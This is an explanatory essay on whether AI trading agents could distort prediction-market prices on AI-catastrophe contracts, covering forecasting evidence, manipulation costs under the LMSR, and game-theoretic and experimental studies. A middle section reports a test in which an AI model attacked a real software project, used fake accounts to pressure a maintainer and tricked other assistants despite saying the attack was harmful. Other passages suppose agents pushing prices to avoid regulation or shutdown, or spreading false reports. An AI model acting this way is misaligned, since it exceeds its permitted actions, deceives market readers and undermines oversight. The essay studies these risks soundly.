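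Public, an investing app, added Kalshi's contracts in September. Public's AI turns a customer's request into fixed rules, which the customer must approve before they run as code (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Public calls this an agent, but once the rules are running it is closer to a bot. The AI could still write a bad or slanted rule, but the customer can read it first. If an agent instead makes new decisions each morning, a customer who has turned off approvals may learn of a trade only afterwards.

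### How well AI systems forecast

AI agents could make market prices on catastrophes more accurate if they know something that other traders don't. The best evidence on their general forecasting skill comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The results are more consistent with equal skill than with AI being better. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round for fall 2026.

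The leading systems there include some built specially for forecasting. Ordinary models did less well on Metaculus, where, as of May 2026, they were approaching the accuracy of the site's crowd but remained far below its professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A trading firm could build or buy a specialised system, while a brokerage customer who picks a model from a menu will probably get something closer to an ordinary model.

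Some forecasters doubt the claims of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that none has been rigorous enough to rule out statistical noise or leakage, in which a system tested on past events finds information published after them. One system in the review had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. But that comparison used events that had already happened. The system's developers also tested it on future events, but with only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of market prices.

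Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to ForecastBench's questions. It points out that the market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but its objection matters for AI risk because an AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

Traders also face a harder standard than matching human experts, since they profit only when their estimates are more accurate than the market price. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, so anyone could score as well as the market by copying it. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compares the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 with that price. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it by more than luck could explain.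 The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest.

A forecast worse than the price can still contain information that the price lacks. But an agent that moved the price in a busy market all the way to its own forecast would usually make the price less accurate. Prices on catastrophe contracts with six or eight traders should be easier to improve, because they reflect so little thought.

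### How far an outside incentive can move a price

Skill helps readers only if the agent trades on its honest forecast. Suppose an automated market maker that uses the LMSR, with b set at $10,000, shows a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an agent agrees with that figure. If it cares only about the contract's payout, it has no reason to trade. Now suppose that somebody will gain $100 for every percentage point by which the price falls, and that the agent works for them. It should keep pushing until one more point would cost $100 in expected trading losses. From the expected-profit formula for the LMSR, with belief q and new price p′, that happens when

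b·(q − p′)/(p′(1 − p′)) = $10,000,

since $100 a point is $10,000 for the whole range from 0 to 1. The solution is a price of 5.1%. The agent expects to lose $193 on its shares, and the price change is worth $487.

If the agent gets the $100 for every point the price rises, it should push the price to 31.6%, losing an expected $1,322 on its trades to gain $2,162. The same incentive moves the price down by 5 points but up by 22, because a low price has little room to fall and each further point down costs more. These figures assume that nobody trades against the agent afterwards.

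Traders who push the price down lose money in different outcomes from traders who push it up, which the expected losses don't show. Moving the same market from 10% down to 1% earns the trader $953 if there is no catastrophe and loses $23,026 if there is one. Moving it from 10% up to 20% loses $1,178 if there is no catastrophe. On an extinction contract, a trader who can wait for the payout can therefore push the price down at almost no cost, while a trader who pushes it up loses money in every outcome that anyone survives.

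### The operator's interest

The operator is the company or group that runs the agent. An AI company facing new regulation has a reason to want a low price, since legislators could cite a high one as evidence of danger. Its agent would therefore buy NO shares to push the price down.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to want a higher price. A company that sells safety tools or insurance against AI accidents would benefit from greater alarm. A leading AI laboratory might prefer a high price if it expected strict rules to burden smaller competitors more, or if it wanted investors to think its systems were extraordinarily powerful. If a contract concerned one named company's system, that company's competitors would also have reason to push the price up.

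A group that campaigns for stricter rules would probably buy YES, because a rise from 10% to 20% makes a good headline, while a group that opposes such rules would buy NO. Either might sincerely believe the price was wrong. The campaigners for stricter rules could argue that an extinction contract can be expected to trade below the probability its traders actually believe, and that their purchases were only correcting the price. Buying until the price reached their own estimate would not be manipulation, but a reader who saw the trades could not tell what that estimate was.

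There is already evidence that some Polymarket users trade for reasons other than a contract's payout. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading made up 25% of all buying and selling there over three years (Beyoud, 2025, *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*). The estimated share reached about 60% in December 2024, fell to about 5% in May 2025 and was back at 20% by early October. It was 17% in election markets and 45% in sports markets.

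The researchers suspect that these traders hoped to be given a digital token. Polymarket had hinted that it might issue one, and cryptocurrency companies often give new tokens to their most active users. Wash trading tended to peak after rumours about the token, while genuine trading peaked after news about the events traders were betting on.

Trading between related accounts doesn't necessarily move a price, but it inflates volume, which readers may take as a sign that a lot of money is behind the price. An operator could have AI agents trade this way to make a distorted catastrophe price look credible. This would cost more now, because Polymarket has introduced transaction fees, which it didn't charge during most of the period the researchers studied.

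### The user's instructions

Many trades by AI agents will express the customer's opinion. Robinhood's agent can carry out an order such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". If a customer asked for $200 of YES shares on a catastrophe, the agent's own forecast would not affect the trade. A customer who wanted to draw attention to AI risk could give that order every week, which would push the price up.

Someone whose savings are in AI companies might tell an agent to insure them against a serious AI accident. The agent would pay more for YES than its estimate of the probability, because a dollar would be worth more to the customer after the accident. This would push the price too high, even though the customer isn't trying to mislead anyone.

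A request for steady returns with few losses would have the opposite effect. NO shares on unlikely events pay out almost every time, so the agent might buy them without considering the exact risk much. A NO share bought at 90 cents earns 11% if it pays out. That return is attractive if the contract ends within a year but poor if it ends in 2100, so this instruction would mainly lower the prices of short contracts.

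Finally, a customer might ask an agent for the largest possible gain by the end of the month. If the contract settles years later, the agent would care only about the resale price. It would buy whichever side it expected other traders to want next, or thought it could persuade them to want. Nobody could predict from the instruction alone which side that would be.

Individual customers have limited funds, and Robinhood's agents can spend only what is in their dedicated account. But if thousands of customers gave similar instructions to the same model, their small effects on prices could add up.

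### Goals acquired in training

A language model learns from a vast amount of text, and its developer then trains it further by rewarding some responses and actions over others. This can leave the model with tendencies that neither the operator nor the user chose. Four such tendencies might matter for a catastrophe contract, although none has been established in trading agents.

An agent that preferred to avoid restrictions on AI, or to avoid being shut down, would want a low price, because a high one might lead people to impose controls. An agent that cared strongly about preventing harm might want a high price as a warning, even one above its own estimate. An agent trained to avoid appearing to profit from death might refuse to buy YES on a contract about mass casualties but still be willing to buy NO, which would lower the price. An agent trained above all to complete its task might push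 the price in whichever direction made its current shares more valuable.

An agent's goals besides profit would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. If the evidence supports a 1% risk and an agent buys YES until the price reaches 5 cents, the agent may want to warn people about the risk, or it may be reluctant to give any probability as low as 1%. The effect on the price is the same, but better forecasting would fix only the reluctance.

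### What a dollar is worth to an agent

An agent may also value money after a catastrophe differently from the person it trades for. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the expected balance of a customer's account. An extinction contract trades at 3 cents, and the agent thinks the true probability is 10%. If it spends $100 on YES shares, it gets about 3,333 of them, with an expected payout of $333. The trade is excellent by the literal wording of the instruction but terrible for the customer, who loses the $100 in every future in which they survive.

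The agent that reads its instructions too literally would therefore make the price more informative. It values a dollar paid after extinction at a full dollar, so it will buy until the price reaches its estimate of the probability, which no self-interested human would do. An agent that understood what its customer wanted would refuse the trade, and the usual downward bias would remain.

An agent may also treat waiting differently from a person. In the earlier example of a ten-year contract, a person would pay no more than 67 cents for a NO share. An agent that considered only the final payout, and ignored what the money could earn in the meantime, would pay up to 99 cents. Its purchases would correct an inflated YES price at its customer's expense.

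An AI agent trading its own money might expect to keep running after humans were extinct. Its winnings would be useful only if someone settled the contract and other machines accepted dollars. On Polymarket, an extinction contract could resolve YES only if some of the cryptocurrency owners who vote on outcomes were also AI agents. An agent that expected to collect and spend its winnings, and to need money more than it does now, would push the price above its own estimate of the probability. One that expected the payment system to fail would, like a human trader, not buy YES.

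### Evidence that models do things nobody asked for

Some evidence that an AI agent would depart from its operator's wishes comes from outside finance. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to attack a real software project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants.

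UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

One explanation is that the model wrongly believed the maintainer was part of the simulation, as it wrote in its reasoning at the time. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a fully simulated setting. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16, it still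 attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the exception, but the researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. The replays may also have seemed artificial to the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation.

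Mythos 5 pursued its task by means that its operators had not allowed, but these results do not show that it wanted to harm the maintainer or had any view about the future of AI. The closest equivalent in a prediction market is the agent that must show a large gain by the end of the month. It might buy YES shares on an AI disaster and then use fake accounts to spread a false report of one. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that current models would lower the price of a catastrophe contract to protect AI from regulation.

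The experiments also suggest that a platform would learn little by asking an agent whether it would manipulate a price, because Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the attack and then carried it out.

Incidents as serious as these seem to be rare. After other Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity. Most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model had the internet access needed to reach an outside system, so the full count can't be used to calculate how often models with access do this. The search also did not cover the AISI incident.

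Evidence from markets themselves is milder. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) found that AI traders tended to reveal less in public messages than in their private notes in 99% of its laboratory prediction markets, whether or not their instructions told them to be strategic. A profit-seeking human would also keep useful information from competitors, so this is not a sign of a hidden goal.

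None of the sources cited here documents an AI agent distorting the price of a catastrophe contract. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because Polymarket's public record shows what a wallet bought and when, but not whether a language model made the decision or what probability it assigned. An agent that overestimates the risk makes the same trades as one trying to frighten people. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of its reasoning. Robinhood says its support staff can look up what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, but an anonymous Polymarket wallet comes with no such record.

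## When other traders can correct a biased trader

An AI agent that pushes a price away from its own estimate gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing the price back. If enough traders do so, a reader doesn't need to know what the agent wanted. Whether they do depends on how much they would earn and whether they can tell a biased trade from an informed one.

### The manipulator as a source of profit

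Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that a manipulator can make prices more accurate on average. They start from a standard kind of market model introduced by the economist Albert Kyle. In its simplest form, one informed trader knows what an asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value given that total.

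Let σ be the typical size of the noise traders' orders and s the typical gap between the asset's true value and its starting price. The informed trader's most profitable order is σ/s times the actual gap, and the expected profit is σs/2. If the noise doubles, the informed trader can double the order without revealing more information, because the extra noise hides it. Expected profit doubles too, and the price is exactly as accurate as before.

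Hanson and Oprea then let traders choose how much effort to put into finding information. When the potential profit is larger, traders now do more research, which makes the price more accurate.

In this model, the manipulator has a target price and loses more the further the market price is from it. Other traders know which targets are likely but not the actual one, so they can offset only the manipulator's average effect on the price. If an AI company's agent lowers the price of a catastrophe contract by 3 points on average, traders who know this will add 3 points back. They can't predict whether the agent will lower it by zero or 6 points on a given day, and that unpredictable part works like extra noise.

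In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson distinguishes a manipulator's effect on the price from the effect on average accuracy. If everyone else's behaviour stays the same, a manipulator who buys does raise the price. The gain in accuracy is an average over all the aims a manipulator might have had and all the information traders might have found, so a single catastrophe price on a given day could still be distorted by manipulation.

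### What the argument assumes

The first version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit. Hanson's chapter in *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) assumes only that the market has a few wealthy participants or enough less wealthy ones. He makes an exception for risks to the whole economy, which rational traders may be unable to absorb. Hanson thinks the exception hardly matters because most information markets don't estimate such risks, but a catastrophe contract does.

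Traders must also know how manipulators tend to behave. Huang and Shoham point out in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2014) that everyone in Hanson and Oprea's model knows the average and spread of the manipulator's possible targets. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the AI agents that brokerages began offering in 2026.

Huang and Shoham add that the result does not apply to market scoring rules. An example shows why. Suppose a study would reveal whether the risk of catastrophe is 5% or 15%, which traders consider equally likely, and an LMSR market with b at $10,000 stands at 10%. A trader who buys the study can expect to earn $145 from it. If a manipulator pushes the price to 2%, the same trader can expect to earn $988. But a trader without the study could earn $843 just by moving the price back to 10%, so the study is still worth only $145. The manipulator's losses reward whoever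 corrects the price first, and they pay for no new research. (If traders can't tell whether the push was manipulation, the study becomes more valuable, because it would help them find out.)

Extra profit improves a market price only if there is something for traders to discover. They can learn more about a company's earnings by doing more research, but it is less clear that more research would settle whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%.

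Hanson's chapter also describes how a market could become both more accurate and more harmful. Terrorists might distort the price on an attack most when they planned a large one, so the market would miss the worst attacks more often even as its average error fell. An AI company could have the same incentive if it most wanted a low price when its own system was most dangerous. Hanson's partial remedy is to have traders estimate the amount of harm as well as whether the event will occur.

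### What it costs to hold a catastrophe price down

Suppose the true risk is 10%, traders know this, and the LMSR market again has b at $10,000. A manipulator who wants the price at 2% has to buy about 16,900 NO shares for $16,094. If no catastrophe comes, the shares pay out and the manipulator makes $852. If it does come, the manipulator loses the whole $16,094. The expected result is

0.9 × $852 − 0.1 × $16,094 ≈ −$843.

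An AI company that valued the lower price at more than $843 would therefore find the push worthwhile. Nine times out of ten, it would get both the lower price and $852.

A trader who corrects the price by buying YES from 2% back up to 10% spends $852 and has an expected profit of $843, which is exactly what the manipulator expects to lose. But YES pays only if the catastrophe happens. A trader to whom a dollar afterwards is worth a tenth as much (v = 0.1) stops buying YES at 1.1 cents. At 2 cents, this trader would rather buy NO, which pushes the price down further. Only traders with a v above about 0.18 would buy any YES at 2 cents. If everyone in the market is below that, nobody corrects the price, even though they all know that the true risk is 10%. An AI agent that counted a dollar paid after the catastrophe at full value would restore the price, at its customer's expense.

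Traders have more reason to correct a price that is too high than one that is too low, because they correct a high price by buying NO, which pays out while they are alive to spend the money. But they have to wait for that payout, so they will tolerate some overpricing. On a ten-year contract, a trader who puts the risk at 10% and can earn 4% a year elsewhere would not buy NO until YES rose above about 39 cents.

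The manipulator can also push the price down again after each correction. If this happens every day for 30 days, with correctors restoring the price to 10% each time, the manipulator's expected loss grows to about $25,300. That might be enough to discourage a small campaign group, though probably not a large company. If no catastrophe follows, the correctors will have lost about $25,600, even though they were right about the risk.

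### How quickly a correction comes

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market to see how long a rich, biased trader could distort the price. In each round, every bettor received a noisy signal of public opinion and combined it with their previous belief. The biased trader moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money, and the distortion faded as the others traded against it. It lasted longer when the other bettors learned slowly or followed the market price.

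Errors last much longer when bettors learn slowly. In the model, a typical bettor gives 30% of the weight to the old belief in each round, so only about 3% of an initial error remains after three rounds. A bettor who gives the old belief 90% of the weight still has 73% of the error after three rounds. Both eventually recover because new evidence about the true answer keeps arriving. Evidence about AI catastrophe arrives irregularly, and experts disagree about what it means, so a distorted price could last much longer than in the simulation.

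The price itself may also mislead traders. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that later trades undo only part of a manipulation. Some traders treat the manipulated price as evidence and move their beliefs towards it, and the correction slows as the price nears its original level. Markets should be easier to manipulate when they have few traders and when those traders have more to learn from the price. Many catastrophe contracts have fewer than ten traders, and a person with no firm view on extinction has good reason to consider what others think.

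### Alice, Bob and the cost of being believed

A commenter on Hanson's post asked how an insider with real information could prove they were not a manipulator. Chen and colleagues give an answer in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* for a market where two traders, Alice and Bob, each trade once under the LMSR. The example below uses their model with figures chosen for a catastrophe contract.

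Suppose traders bet on "no catastrophe", so a high price means a low risk. Alice trades for an AI company and has private evidence. If the evidence is good news, she believes the chance of no catastrophe is 95%, and if it is bad news, she believes it is 80%. Alice trades first. Bob, who has no evidence of his own, sees her trade and then moves the price to the probability he now believes. Alice receives her trading profit plus an outside gain that rises with Bob's final price. Bob knows all of this except which news Alice has.

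If Alice believes f but moves the price to r, her expected trading profit falls by

L(f, r) = b·[f·ln(f/r) + (1−f)·ln((1−f)/(1−r))].

When b is $10,000, Alice gives up $1,398 if she has bad news and reports 95% instead of 80%. If she would gain less than that outside the market by fooling Bob, she won't lie. Bob can then believe a report of 95%, and honest trading is an equilibrium, meaning neither of them could do better by changing strategy alone.

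Now suppose a final price of 95% is worth $3,000 more to Alice's company than a final price of 80%, or $200 per percentage point. Lying costs $1,398 but would earn $3,000 if Bob believed it, so he can no longer trust a report of 95%. If Alice really does have good news, she has the same problem as the commenter's insider.

She can solve it by overshooting. Let Y_T be the highest price that an Alice with bad news would be willing to report if doing so convinced Bob that her news was good. (Chen and colleagues call bad news T and good news H.) It is the price at which lying costs exactly what it gains:

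L(80%, Y_T) = $3,000, which gives Y_T ≈ 98.02%.

Alice has nothing to gain by reporting 98.02% if her news is bad. If her news is good, she gives up only about $166 by doing so, because she thinks the catastrophe that would cost her money is much less likely than she would with bad news. So if she reports 98.02%, Bob can conclude that her news is good. He moves the price back to 95% and expects to earn the $166 that she gave up.

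This is a separating equilibrium because Alice trades differently depending on her news, so her trade reveals it. The final price is correct in both cases. But after Alice trades and before Bob does, the market shows a 2% risk of catastrophe that neither trader believes, which would mislead anyone who read the price then.

The method works only if an Alice with good news is willing to report a high enough price. Let Y_H be the highest price she would report to be believed. Chen and colleagues prove that full revelation is possible if and only if Y_H is at least Y_T. In the example, Y_H is above 99.99%, so the condition holds easily. It always holds when Alice's and Bob's evidence is independent, because both kinds of Alice then gain the same amount from being believed to have good news, and the one who does have it loses less by reporting too high a price.

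The condition can fail if Bob has evidence related to Alice's. Suppose that when her news is good, Bob's own evidence usually settles the question, so being believed is worth only $100 to her. When her news is bad, his evidence usually leaves the question open, so a successful lie is still worth $3,000. Alice would then go no higher than about 97.5% with good news but up to 98.02% with bad news, so Bob could not tell from her report which she had.

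Even when separation is possible, Alice and Bob may end up in a pooling equilibrium, in which her trade hides at least some of her information. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and Bob treats every report except 95% as a sign of bad news. Alice then reports 95% whatever she knows. Bob learns nothing from this and moves the price to 87.5%, a 12.5% risk, whether the true risk is 5% or 20%. Alice still gains from lying when she has bad news, because the lie costs her $1,398 and the final price is worth $1,500 more to her company than 80% would be.

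Chen and colleagues consider separation the more natural outcome in many cases, though they say it is hard to tell which equilibrium real traders would reach. The pooling here depends on Bob suspecting bad news even after Alice reports 99%. That suspicion is hard to defend, because if Alice had bad news, she would give up $4,287 by reporting 99% and could gain at most $3,000.

### When Bob can't tell whether Alice has a stake

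Bob could work out what a report of 98% meant because he knew that Alice had an outside gain and how large it was. Chen and colleagues also consider the case where Bob knows only the probability that Alice has such a gain. They prove that if the gain is large enough to make lying worthwhile, her report cannot fully reveal what she knows.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the market revealed everything. An Alice with good news and no stake doesn't care what Bob concludes, so she reports 95%, and Bob would have to believe her. But then an Alice with bad news and a stake would also report 95%, paying $1,398 to gain $3,000. Bob would be wrong to believe that report, which contradicts the assumption. The Alice without a stake wouldn't overshoot to set herself apart, because she has no reason to spend $166 on being believed.

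Suppose that 30% of traders have a stake, that good and bad news are equally likely, and that everyone with a stake reports 95% regardless of the news. Out of 100 traders, 50 report 95% because their news is good and 15 because they are bluffing. Bob should therefore infer a 23% chance of bad news from a 95% report, which implies a catastrophe risk of about 8.5%. He moves the price there whether the true risk is 5% or 20%.

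| Traders with a stake | Chance that a 95% report is a bluff | Catastrophe risk that Bob infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 9% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 23% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 38% | 10.6% |

Bluffing works best when it is rare. If only 1% of traders have a stake, a bluff makes a 20% risk look like 5.1%. As bluffs become more common, each one has less effect, but so do honest reports of good news. Bob's inference is still correct on average. If 30% of traders had a stake, about 8.5% of the cases behind a 95% report would end in catastrophe. The price is therefore calibrated, but it no longer distinguishes the dangerous cases from the safer ones.

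Traders with a stake and good news might prefer to overshoot to 98%, as before. Bob would then believe them, and the remaining reports of 95% would look more suspicious, with an implied risk of 9.5%. Oddly, Bob would trust a trader with a known motive to lie more than one without.

Huang and Shoham study a more extreme manipulator, who has no private evidence, wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about trading losses. If the honest trader knows who the manipulator is, they ignore the manipulator's trade. If the honest trader doesn't know that manipulators exist, the manipulator imitates someone with the best possible news, and the honest trader believes it. When the honest trader is unsure whether they face a manipulator, the manipulator does best by choosing at random among several favourable reports, because always making the most extreme one would arouse suspicion. A platform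 that watched only for the most extreme trades could miss this manipulation.

### AI agents in Alice's place

An AI agent trading through an anonymous wallet is similar to the Alice whose stake Bob can't see, except that Bob also doesn't know which way the agent wants the price to go. Suppose that 15% of traders want the risk to look low, another 15% want it to look high, and all of them bluff when their news doesn't suit them. Bob now has reason to doubt reports of both 95% and 80%. He infers a risk of about 7% from a report of 95%, instead of the 5% he would infer if all traders were honest. From a report of 80%, he infers about 18% instead of 20%. Bluffs in both directions therefore move the price towards the middle and make it respond less to real evidence.

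Prices can still reveal the truth when manipulators oppose each other. In *A Battle of Informed Traders and the Market Game Foundations*, Peck studies a market in which informed traders try to mislead everyone else in opposite directions. In equilibrium, the first round of prices reveals the truth. This result depends on a limit on short sales, which are bets that a price will fall. Without the limit, there is also an equilibrium in which prices don't reveal the truth.

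A company that openly runs an agent could use the overshooting strategy if other traders knew roughly what the company stood to gain. Rules requiring operators to disclose their interests could help. But the larger the stake, the more extreme the trade has to be. If fooling Bob were worth $10,000, an Alice with good news would have to push the displayed risk below 0.06%, at an expected cost of about $1,770.

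Disclosure by the operator would help less with goals that an agent acquired in training. Nobody would know how much money such an agent would give up to move the price, so Bob could not calculate how large a trade would prove that its news was good. Even if the agent's estimate was honest, it might not overshoot, because overshooting requires it to plan around other traders' suspicions. And if it would accept any loss to get the price it wanted, no trade would be expensive enough to prove that its news was good.

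Costly signals have a more basic problem in an extinction contract. An overly optimistic report costs Alice money only because of what she loses if the catastrophe happens. In the example, reporting a 95% chance of no catastrophe instead of 80% earns her an extra $1,719 if there is no catastrophe and loses her $13,863 if there is. If a dollar after a catastrophe is worth only a tenth as much to her as a dollar without one, the lie goes from costing her $1,398 on average to being worth about $1,100, before counting any outside gain. Bob could allow for this if he knew how much she valued money after a catastrophe, but with an unfamiliar agent he would have to guess that too.

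In the model, Bob also has advantages that real traders may lack. He values money equally in every outcome, has enough of it to finish the correction, and always trades after Alice. Chen and colleagues show that their results extend to several traders in Bob's position, as long as each trades once and has nothing to gain outside the market. Those results don't cover traders who use the contract as insurance.

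The model also doesn't let Alice trade again after Bob corrects the price, so it leaves out bluffing for later profit. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen and colleagues found that if traders can keep taking turns indefinitely and their private information is independent, no equilibrium reveals all of that information in a finite number of trades.

The order of trading matters even more when a manipulator is involved. Huang and Shoham note that a manipulator who trades last can set the price as high as the market allows, even if everyone knows who it is. A catastrophe contract may have no last trade for decades, but a newspaper or a legislative committee reads the price at a particular moment. A manipulator who knows when that will be can push the price up just beforehand, and if other traders correct it an hour later, the newspaper or committee will already have the wrong figure.

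## What experiments show about deliberate manipulation

How long a newspaper would keep finding a distorted price depends on how quickly traders correct it. Researchers who have deliberately distorted prices, or studied others who did, report effects lasting from a few minutes to at least 60 days. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), earlier research largely concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate. But much of that research covered elections and horse races, where traders have plenty of other information and soon learn the result.

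### Paying people to distort a price

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. Their volunteers traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the volunteers knew one of the two wrong amounts and the rest knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In one treatment, the experimenters offered half the traders a bonus that rose with the median price.

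In one experiment, traders who were offered a bonus for pushing the price up made higher offers, but the market's prices were no less accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) explains that the other traders knew which way the bonus would push the price, and adjusted the price at which they would accept an offer. A high bid would normally suggest that the bidder had good news about the asset, but here it could come from a trader seeking the bonus, giving the others a chance to sell for more than the asset was worth.

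The manipulators also had a reason to bid less, because a higher median benefited everyone with a bonus, no matter who paid to raise it. Each would have preferred to leave the expensive bidding to the others.

Deck and colleagues designed a harder test that favoured the manipulator. Eight traders had 300 units of money each and bet on whether the answer was "Black" or "White". Each had a private clue that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they traded alongside a manipulator who knew the answer and had 1,200 units, a third of the market's money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much a separate group of forecasters, who watched the trading, bet on the wrong answer, so trading losses cost the manipulator nothing.

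In two sessions without manipulators, average prices had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with what the traders' clues jointly implied. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price was useless. Forecasters with no experience did worse than they would have by guessing. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, although they had no reason to try.

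In the last four rounds, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat. Traders therefore had no consistent bias to correct for, unlike traders in the 2006 experiment.

The open offers to buy and sell still contained information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell instead of the price. A manipulator who knew this could post misleading offers too. The experiment had only one session of each kind, so some of the difference may come from the particular people who took part.

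Even unsuccessful manipulation could make a market less useful. *Manipulation and Mistrust in Prediction Markets* (2022) reports an experiment in which people playing managers made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation, because they stopped relying on good prices.

### Horse races and elections

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, reports placing bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelling them. The bets visibly moved the odds relative to those on similar horses but had almost no net effect on how much other people bet. Some bettors seem to have taken the large bets as a tip and others did not, and Camerer concludes that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The effect was gone within about 20 minutes, but Camerer had cancelled the bets after about 12, so other bettors did not need to spend anything to bring the odds back.

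Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied cases in which traders left their money in the market. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on the betting site TradeSports sold so many shares in George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a 13-point drop that September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

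The October trades may still have achieved their purpose. They involved about $20,000, and Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the seller would have lost a little over 10% of that by buying the shares back immediately. The Wall Street Journal and Time both covered the episode. A full-page advertisement in the Journal would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers and found 19 accusations that somebody had bet heavily to move the odds in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944. Prices mostly returned to near their previous level within days. But after alleged manipulation by Democrats, the average across national, state and city races was still above its earlier range five days later. These were only accusations, and some of the price changes may have been responses to real news.

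To avoid that problem, one of the two economists made the trades himself. During the 2000 presidential campaign, he traded on 11 planned occasions on the Iowa Electronic Market, a small university-run exchange. He used the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which party to back. His trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. He made them in the evening, when few other traders were likely to be watching. Half of the average effect on prices disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

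### Random pushes in 817 markets

Eleven trades are too few to reveal a small effect that lasts for weeks. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi report a much larger experiment on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought YES shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought NO shares in the second until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. About an eighth of the markets concerned AI.

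The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the 60-day correction came in the first week.

Some markets had settled by day 60, so their final prices no longer depended on the trades. In the 771 still open, the gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down was 5.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6 to 8.1. Compared with untouched markets, prices were still about 3.3 points too high after an upward push and about 2.6 points too low after a downward one. On average, about three-fifths of a 5-point push remained after two months.

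Each push was also cheap, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by 5 points. Users could not exchange mana for dollars, but they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, so no push cost more than the equivalent of $2. Automated traders seeking to exploit mispricing already placed a large portion of Manifold's trades, but they did not remove the effect.

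Some markets recovered much faster than others in the first week:

| Feature of the market | Share of the push undone where the feature was present or above the median | Share undone in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |

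Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and the difference for total volume could easily be due to chance. These features were also not randomly assigned, so popular questions may have recovered faster for some other reason. But the pattern matches what Rasooly and Rozzi's model had predicted.

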